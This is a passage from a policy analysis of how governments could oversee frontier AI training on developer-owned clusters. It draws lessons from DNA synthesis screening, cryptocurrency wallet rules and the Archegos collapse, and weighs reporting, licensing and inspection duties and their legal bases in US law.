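The policy still has large gaps. It covers only recipients of federal life sciences funding, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. The policy also applies only to new machines, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, warned in the same article that someone could order many fragments shorter than the 50-unit screening minimum from different suppliers and join them, which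 resembles splitting a training run among several clouds.

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would extend screening to private buyers by covering companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to anyone in the United States. A laboratory that prints DNA only for itself would not be a "covered provider", so any control over how it uses the machine would probably have to work through the manufacturer.

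Other countries are further behind. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. A determined buyer may not need a DNA synthesis machine at all. The machines are also spreading. SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India* describes an agreement to distribute one of them in India, which has no national screening policy, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The European Union is considering mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to adopt the law in 2027.

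The new policy in the United States does not take full effect until October 2027, 20 years after the Venter Institute report, so it is too early to judge the results there.

### Cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency exchanges in the United States must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, much as banks do. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency, confirmed in 2013 that its rules for money transmitters applied to these exchanges.

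A self-hosted wallet is software, or a small device, that stores the secret keys controlling the owner's coins. The owner can send coins to someone else without going through such a company, and FinCEN does not treat a person who does this on their own behalf as a money transmitter. The wallet's developer normally cannot see the owner's identity or stop a transfer.

In December 2020, FinCEN proposed using the exchanges to cover part of this gap. If a customer moved more than $10,000 in a day to or from self-hosted wallets, the exchange would have to report it. For transfers above $3,000, the exchange would have to keep records that included the other party's name and physical address.

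FinCEN at first allowed only 15 days for comments, over the Christmas holidays, and still received more than 7,000. Critics pointed out that customers sometimes send coins to an automated program, which has no name or address. They also argued that the rule would drive people away from exchanges and leave investigators with less information. The Biden administration extended the comment period but never finalized the rule.

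The European Union adopted a milder version, which has applied since 30 December 2024. An exchange must collect information about the sender and recipient whenever a customer deals with a self-hosted wallet. Above €1,000, it must also check whether the wallet belongs to its own customer. The customer can prove ownership by signing a message with the wallet's secret key or by sending a small agreed amount. Committees of the European Parliament had wanted exchanges to verify the identity of the person behind the wallet, but the final law dropped this requirement for wallets belonging to anyone other than the customer.

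From July 2027, a second EU law will ban exchanges from offering anonymous accounts and require them to assess the risks of dealing with self-hosted wallets. It exempts companies that only supply the wallets and have no control over them. Neither law requires anyone to report a transfer between two self-hosted wallets.

Investigators can often manage without such a report because most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger. The ledger lists wallet addresses instead of names, but an exchange can often supply the name when coins reach a customer's account. After hackers stole about 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016, most of the coins stayed in a wallet that one of the thieves controlled. Investigators followed the coins that moved, partly through accounts at other exchanges, and in 2022 seized about 94,000 bitcoins, then worth $3.6 billion. Screening at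 the exchanges therefore helped the investigation even though the thief kept most of the coins elsewhere.

### Archegos

Hedge fund managers who invest other people's money in the United States generally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The largest also file confidential quarterly reports on their borrowing and main lenders. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to exempt family offices, which manage one family's wealth, because they have no outside clients to protect.

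Bill Hwang's hedge fund, Tiger Asia, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. Hwang returned the outside investors' money and turned the firm into a family office, Archegos Capital Management. From then on, he managed only his own fortune and did not have to register.

But Archegos still needed banks. It made most of its investments through total return swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client any gain on a stock and the client pays the bank any loss, plus a fee. The bank usually buys the stock to protect itself. Because the bank was the legal owner, Archegos did not have to disclose its stakes publicly, even when they were equivalent to a large part of a company's shares.

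Between March 2020 and March 2021, Hwang's capital grew from about $1.5 billion to $36 billion, and his total positions from $10 billion to $160 billion. By then, a fall of about 22.5% in his positions would have wiped out his capital. In the last full week of March 2021, ViacomCBS shares, one of his largest positions, lost more than half their value. Archegos could not pay what it owed, and the banks rushed to sell the shares they held. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, and Morgan Stanley and UBS close to $1 billion each.

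A review that Credit Suisse commissioned from the law firm Paul, Weiss found that its risk staff knew in 2020 that potential exposure to Archegos was far above the bank's $20 million limit. Credit Suisse had been trying to get Archegos to accept stricter collateral terms. But in the weeks before the collapse, while Archegos put off discussing them, the bank still paid it $2.4 billion in gains on its swaps. Credit Suisse was risking billions of dollars on a client from which it had earned only about $16 million in 2020.

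Each bank could see its own swaps with Archegos but not those at other banks. Archegos employees lied about the rest of the portfolio, and in 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation. Competition also made the banks less cautious. Bloomberg reported that Goldman Sachs had refused to deal with Hwang as late as 2018 because of the Tiger Asia case, but later accepted him as a client while rivals were earning fees from him.

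In 2021 a House committee approved a bill to limit the registration exemption to family offices with $750 million or less, but it did not become law. The SEC proposed requiring investors with very large swap positions to disclose them publicly, but never adopted the proposal. Since November 2021, dealers have reported their swaps to central databases under rules the SEC wrote before the collapse. The SEC can search these databases, so it could in principle add up one client's positions across several banks.

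### How well the cases fit frontier training

The table compares the three cases with a developer that trains on its own machines.

| | Benchtop DNA | Self-hosted wallet | Archegos | Owned training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of self-supply | Roughly tens of thousands of dollars or more | Little or nothing | A large private fortune | About $8 billion for 100,000 GB300s, excluding the building |
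| Suppliers still needed | The machine's manufacturer, and often its supplier of chemicals | None for a direct transfer; usually an exchange to obtain ordinary money | A small group of large banks | A few chip designers and foundries, and usually a power company |
| Visibility | A machine in an ordinary laboratory | No site, but a public record of most transfers | A known office with hidden positions | A very large building, with hidden use |

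The biggest difference between frontier training and DNA synthesis or cryptocurrency is cost. A regulator could not visit every wallet owner and would have trouble finding every old DNA synthesizer, but only a handful of companies can pay billions of dollars for a cluster. Even if hardware became a hundred times cheaper, a cluster with the computing power of 100,000 GB300s would still cost about $80 million, and the largest developers would probably spend their savings on bigger clusters. A regulator could therefore impose a duty directly on every owner of a frontier cluster, as the House bill would have done with large family offices.

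Cheap hardware would make the situation for models below the frontier more like that for DNA synthesis. If a fixed amount of training became enough to produce a dangerous model and its cost kept falling, more people and organizations could own the necessary hardware, and supervising all of them directly would become less practical. Old machines would also matter more, as they do under the new DNA policy.

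Fewer companies sell frontier-scale accelerators than sell synthetic DNA, and a regulator could require them to report large buyers. But screening inside the machine is harder for accelerators than for DNA synthesizers. A synthesizer's manufacturer can build in a useful check because every job contains a sequence that software can compare with known threats before the machine prints it. An accelerator receives numbers to multiply, and there is no list of dangerous training runs to compare them with. A check inside the chip could perhaps limit the scale of a run, but it could not judge the finished model in advance.

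The cryptocurrency rules rely on owners coming back to an exchange, usually because they want ordinary money. A developer has no similar need to return to the cloud, since it can train a model and serve users on its own machines. An EU-style rule would help only with mixed arrangements, such as when a developer moves a partly trained model from its own cluster to a rented one. The cloud company could then ask where the earlier training took place and how much computing it used.

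Archegos's banks had more power over their client than a chip seller has over a buyer. They could demand more collateral or refuse new trades at any time, and they stood to lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. A chip seller has usually been paid by the time training begins, and does not bear the loss if the model causes harm. The banks still failed to catch the problem, so it would be risky to rely on individual chip sellers or lenders to notice one on their own. The government would need to combine their records, as the SEC can now do with swaps.

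AI regulators can use satellite images and permits to find a large training site, whereas nothing about Archegos's office indicated the size of its positions. But there is no public ledger of training runs, so regulators who find a site still depend on its owner to tell them what happens inside.

A regulator would at least have more time to obtain that account. If Archegos had been registered and subject to quarterly reporting, its figures for the end of 2020 would have been due around 1 March 2021, less than four weeks before it collapsed, and would have left out its growth in 2021. A frontier cluster usually takes a year or more to plan and build, and a large training run then lasts for months. Quarterly reports would have been almost useless for a portfolio that changed as fast as Archegos's, but they could still reach a regulator before a training run began.

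## Which duties would still apply when the developer owns its facility?

A government can still learn about an owned training site by placing a reporting duty on someone other than a cloud company. It could ask the landlord (if there is one), the owner of the accelerators or the developer, and it could send inspectors. The United States came closest to doing this in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed requiring owners to report very large clusters, but no final rule followed.

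| Design | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Who checks | What it misses | Legal authority in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord screening | Landlord or colocation operator | Megawatts leased, type of cooling | Regulator, using power and permit records | Sites with no landlord; what the machines do | Emergency powers for foreign tenants; otherwise the Defense Production Act or a new statute |
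| Cluster reporting | Owner of the accelerators | Operations per second, or megawatts | Regulator, using sellers' and power records | What the machines do; smaller clusters | Defense Production Act or a new statute |
| Licensing and inspection | Owner or operator | Building or running a large site | Inspectors | Undeclared sites and sites abroad | New statute for licenses |
| Developer reporting | Developer | Operations in a training run, sometimes revenue | Regulator or outside auditor | Runs that the developer hides or undercounts | State law or a new federal statute |

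### Screening by landlords and colocation operators

An identification rule for landlords has to depend on something they can observe, because they don't know how many FLOP their tenants' servers perform. The lease normally states how many megawatts the tenant may draw. The landlord also knows how much power each rack can receive and whether the cooling system pipes liquid to the chips, which both help distinguish a hall built for accelerators from an ordinary one. The government could require landlords to identify any tenant that leases more than, for example, 20 megawatts in a hall built for accelerators, along with the tenant's ultimate parent, the owner of the servers, and any subtenants the landlord knows of.

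WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) already advises developers of US data centers to set up know-your-customer and end-use checks for tenants as well as cloud customers, as part of complying with export controls. A landlord leasing out a whole building will have studied its tenant's finances anyway, so the checks should add little work.

This duty would cover Meta's Hyperion site, where the joint venture would be the landlord. It would do less at Abilene, where Crusoe would name Oracle as its tenant and the regulator would have to ask Oracle about OpenAI. It would not cover Colossus 2 or Prometheus, which have no landlord. A developer could avoid the duty by buying its building, which costs much less than the chips inside.

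The Commerce Department could not simply add landlords to its 2024 proposed rule, because a building lease almost certainly falls outside the rule's definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

### Reporting by the owner of the cluster

Executive Order 14110, as published in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The owner would report the cluster's existence, its location and its total computing power. Until the department set its own conditions, a cluster counted if it met three tests:

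- its machines were all in a single data center
- a network of over 100 gigabits per second connected them
- it had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI

The duty to report a large enough cluster applied whether or not the owner had customers, so it would have covered both a cluster that xAI used only for itself and one that Oracle rented out.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning very capable models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security then proposed a permanent reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). American companies would have to notify the bureau each quarter if they conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, acquired a cluster above 10²⁰ operations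 per second, or planned to do either within six months.

The bureau would reply with questions about the company's training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and how the model had performed in safety tests. The company would have 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, it would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report, so the bureau would notice if it stopped reporting.

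A developer that left the cloud would still have had to report a training run, and this duty would have covered American developers too.

The proposal covered companies formed under US law and individuals located in the United States, but apparently not a foreign company that only owned machines there. An Irish financing company that owned a cluster in Texas might not have had to report it. An American developer that leased the machines and ran them itself probably would have, because "coming into possession" of a cluster was enough to trigger the requirement.

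AGORA's entry on the proposal listed it as not finalized in November 2024. Two months later, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the proposal.

### What the threshold would cover

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second equals roughly 100,000 H100s. When the bureau made its proposal, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. This fits Epoch AI's data, in which the largest site in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100 equivalents. Each of the five largest sites of November 2026 exceeds the cluster threshold several times over.

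Faster chips lower the number needed to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so about 44,000 of them would reach it. About 800 of Cerebras' wafer-scale processors would reach it at their advertised speed. Because the threshold is based on total computing speed, a developer can't escape the duty by buying fewer, faster chips. As computing becomes cheaper, more companies will come under the duty unless the department raises the threshold.

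The proposal didn't specify how many bits the numbers in each calculation had to have. Counting 8-bit operations would halve the number of chips needed to reach the threshold, to about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s. The bureau could argue for the lower count, and an owner with 70,000 H100s could argue for the higher one. The TPP score used in export controls avoids this ambiguity.

The bureau did settle a similar question by adding the words "without sparsity", which exclude the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for calculations that skip zeros. For an H100, that speed is double the ordinary one.

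A cluster of about 11,000 H100s would be well below the threshold, but running at 40% of peak, it would still reach 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months. Its owner would have to report the training run but not the cluster, so the bureau would depend on the owner to count the operations correctly.

The executive order's test also left out linked sites. A developer with 60,000 H100s in each of two cities could train one model on all 120,000 without having a reportable cluster, since neither data center reached the threshold. The 2024 proposal dropped the single-data-center requirement and counted any set of machines "transitively connected" by a fast enough network. If site A has a fast link to site B, and B has one to C, all three would count as one cluster.

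The proposed regulation required "data center networking" of more than 300 gigabits per second, and an owner could argue that a long-distance fiber line between cities does not qualify. The 300-gigabit threshold could also exclude a cluster with 200-gigabit links, although slower links would make large training runs less efficient. On a broad reading, a company such as Google that connects its sites with fast lines might have one enormous cluster, and its report would not be much use unless it gave the location and capacity of each part.

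### Bills that use megawatts instead

Members of Congress have more recently proposed requiring reports from data center operators because of concern about electricity, water and pollution. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in June 2026, that would require AI facilities above 50 megawatts to report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency. Connected facilities would count together, so an owner could not avoid reporting by dividing a campus into smaller parts. But the agency could impose a penalty only if a report was still missing six months after its due date, and a 100-day training run could have finished by then.

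The Data Center Oversight Act, introduced in October 2026, would also require operators to disclose who owns each site. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* that the Energy Information Administration would publish information on proposed and existing data centers. Companies could be fined up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports.

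A power threshold is easier to check than one in operations per second, but as chips become more efficient, sites can hold more computing power without reaching it. Like existing power and permit records, the reports would not show whether anyone trains models at a site. Congress could make the reports much more useful for AI oversight by asking for the number and type of accelerators, the companies that use them, and whether they are used mainly for training or inference.

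### Licenses and inspections

Under a licensing system, an owner would need approval before it built a large cluster or used it for frontier training. The government could refuse or withdraw a license, whereas a reporting duty only gives it information. Inspectors could count the accelerators, read the power meter and compare both with the owner's records of what ran. If 100,000 H100s could have performed 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP during an inspection period and the records covered only 10²⁶, the owner would have to explain the rest. Idle time would usually account for some of the gap, but a large gap would be suspicious if power use had been steady.

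The most detailed American bill on facilities, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March 2026. The ban would not close existing sites, so owners could go on training there. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", so it is unclear whether replacing old accelerators with new ones would count.

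Its definition of an AI data center could be useful in a narrower law. A site qualifies if its owner or operator uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling for individual components or racks that can receive at least 20 kilowatts. Two eight-GPU H100 servers need more than 20 kilowatts, so almost any rack full of accelerators would meet the rack threshold. Connected sites under common control count together. Twenty megawatts can supply about 12,000 H100s, which could perform roughly 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so the definition would include many sites too small for frontier training.

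The bill would let the Energy Department issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The department would then publish a quarterly report on every AI data center. The report would have to cover subjects including financing arrangements, energy, water, noise and wages, but not training runs, which would not be the main focus of inspections either.

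In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a federal agency that would control frontier development more directly. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, advanced development would pause until the agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. People who tried to get around the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary doesn't mention a register of facilities or inspections, but the agency would have trouble enforcing a pause on privately owned machines without them.

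In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that is much stricter about hardware. It would require countries to register and monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, and to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost a hyperscaler about $500,000, so inspectors would have to deal with universities and ordinary businesses as well as frontier developers. Such a low threshold makes sense for a worldwide halt but would be excessive for a government that only wanted to know about the largest runs.

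A domestic license could copy the terms of the Validated End User program for foreign data centers, but its threshold would need to be high enough that inspectors could visit every licensed site.

### Duties on the developer

Some laws regulate the developer and apply wherever it trains, whether it rents or owns the facility. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives a developer only 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model for the European market has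 passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. None of these laws requires a general report on the developer's clusters, so regulators rely mainly on the developer's own figures for the size of a training run.

### Where the legal authority would come from

Executive Order 14110 relied on two statutes because no single one covered everyone it was meant to reach. It used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for foreign customers of cloud companies, since that act lets the president regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president could probably use the same act to make landlords identify foreign tenants. But when an American developer trains on its own chips in Texas, there is normally no foreign transaction to regulate.

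The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from American developers and cluster owners. The act is meant to ensure that industry can support national defense. It lets the president require reports from "any person", take sworn testimony, and inspect records and premises, including for studies of American industry. The bureau reasoned that makers of military equipment use AI, so the government needed to know which companies could build advanced models and whether those models were safe and secure.

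That reasoning works well for a count of large clusters, which is close to an ordinary industrial survey. It is less convincing for a permanent system of safety reports on commercial models, which a company might challenge in court. The act's power to collect information also doesn't let the government license training runs. Willfully withholding information is a crime, but the maximum fine of $10,000 is small for companies of this size. Individuals can also go to prison for up to a year.

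A president could order such reports again without a new law, as long as the Defense Production Act remained in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that the act has always needed periodic renewal. A few sections are permanent, but the power to require reports is not. The act's authority lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026.

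The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) text of a stopgap funding bill extends the Defense Production Act again. The bill became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Several other programs in that text run only to 11 December 2026. If the Defense Production Act extension ends then too, Congress will need to renew the act again by that date.

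A longer extension is possible. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would keep the act in force until September 2031. A committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate companion as of August. The bill would limit the president's power to put government contracts first to certain emergencies, but would not limit the reporting power in this way.

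A new statute would be a firmer basis for any of these duties, and licensing could hardly work without one. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, so a statute wouldn't have to depend on a foreign customer or a link to military production. A Senate bill on electricity costs, the *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), includes a finding that data centers have a substantial effect on interstate commerce. The bill covers private companies that own, operate or maintain a data center, or plan to within five years, so it would apply to a developer that owns its facility even if the developer had no customers.

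Inspections must also satisfy the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because the hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A law that let officials examine a data center's tenant list or training records should therefore include a warrant procedure or a quick way to challenge a request. This would delay inspections somewhat, but a frontier training run usually lasts long enough for a court to rule before it ends.

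None of the bills had become law by early December 2026, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Broadband Breakfast notes that Democrats will then take control of the House, which may help the environmental reporting bill there. The Senate and President Trump would still have to agree.

### Objections to facility duties

Cost is a weak objection to reporting at frontier scale. The bureau estimated that quarterly reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15 respondents, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. At the hourly cost the department assumed for cloud identity checks, that is about $39,000 per company, compared with about $8 billion for a cluster of 100,000 GB300s. Even ten times that reporting cost would be trivial for the cluster's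 owner.

Inspections would cost the government more. If five inspectors spent two weeks a year at each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, the work would need about 20 full-time staff, plus travel and equipment. The government could afford this, but public-sector salaries might make it hard to hire people who understand these clusters. A threshold as low as 20 megawatts could require many more staff.

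Trade secrets are a better reason for caution. Under the 2024 proposal, a developer would have told the government about training runs up to six months ahead, and a leak could show competitors when to expect its next model. The Defense Production Act prohibits officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defense. A new statute could have a narrower exception. It could also limit the routine report to the location and capacity of a cluster, much of which outsiders can already estimate, and let inspectors read the more sensitive records on site without taking copies.

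A central register could become a target for spies or saboteurs. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, but its proposal had companies send their first notifications by email. Data centers are also at risk of physical attack. WilmerHale notes that drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. But a gigawatt campus is visible from space, so a list of the largest sites would reveal little that a foreign government couldn't already find out. Descriptions of how each company protects its model weights are much more dangerous. The government could keep them out of the register or store them separately on machines with no internet connection.

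Some critics would say that rules for facilities are unnecessary if developers already have to report their models. The model is what may cause harm, and a cluster might be used only to answer users' questions. One good report from the developer would also be simpler than several partial ones from its landlord, its lender and the owner of its chips.

This argument is persuasive when the regulator knows who the developers are and can trust their figures. But a developer that hides a training run will not report the resulting model either, and a regulator without facility records might have no reason to ask about it. With a list of large clusters, the regulator would at least know which companies could have done the training. If the developer also owns the cluster, the regulator should compare the developer's reports with an outside record, such as the chip seller's invoices.
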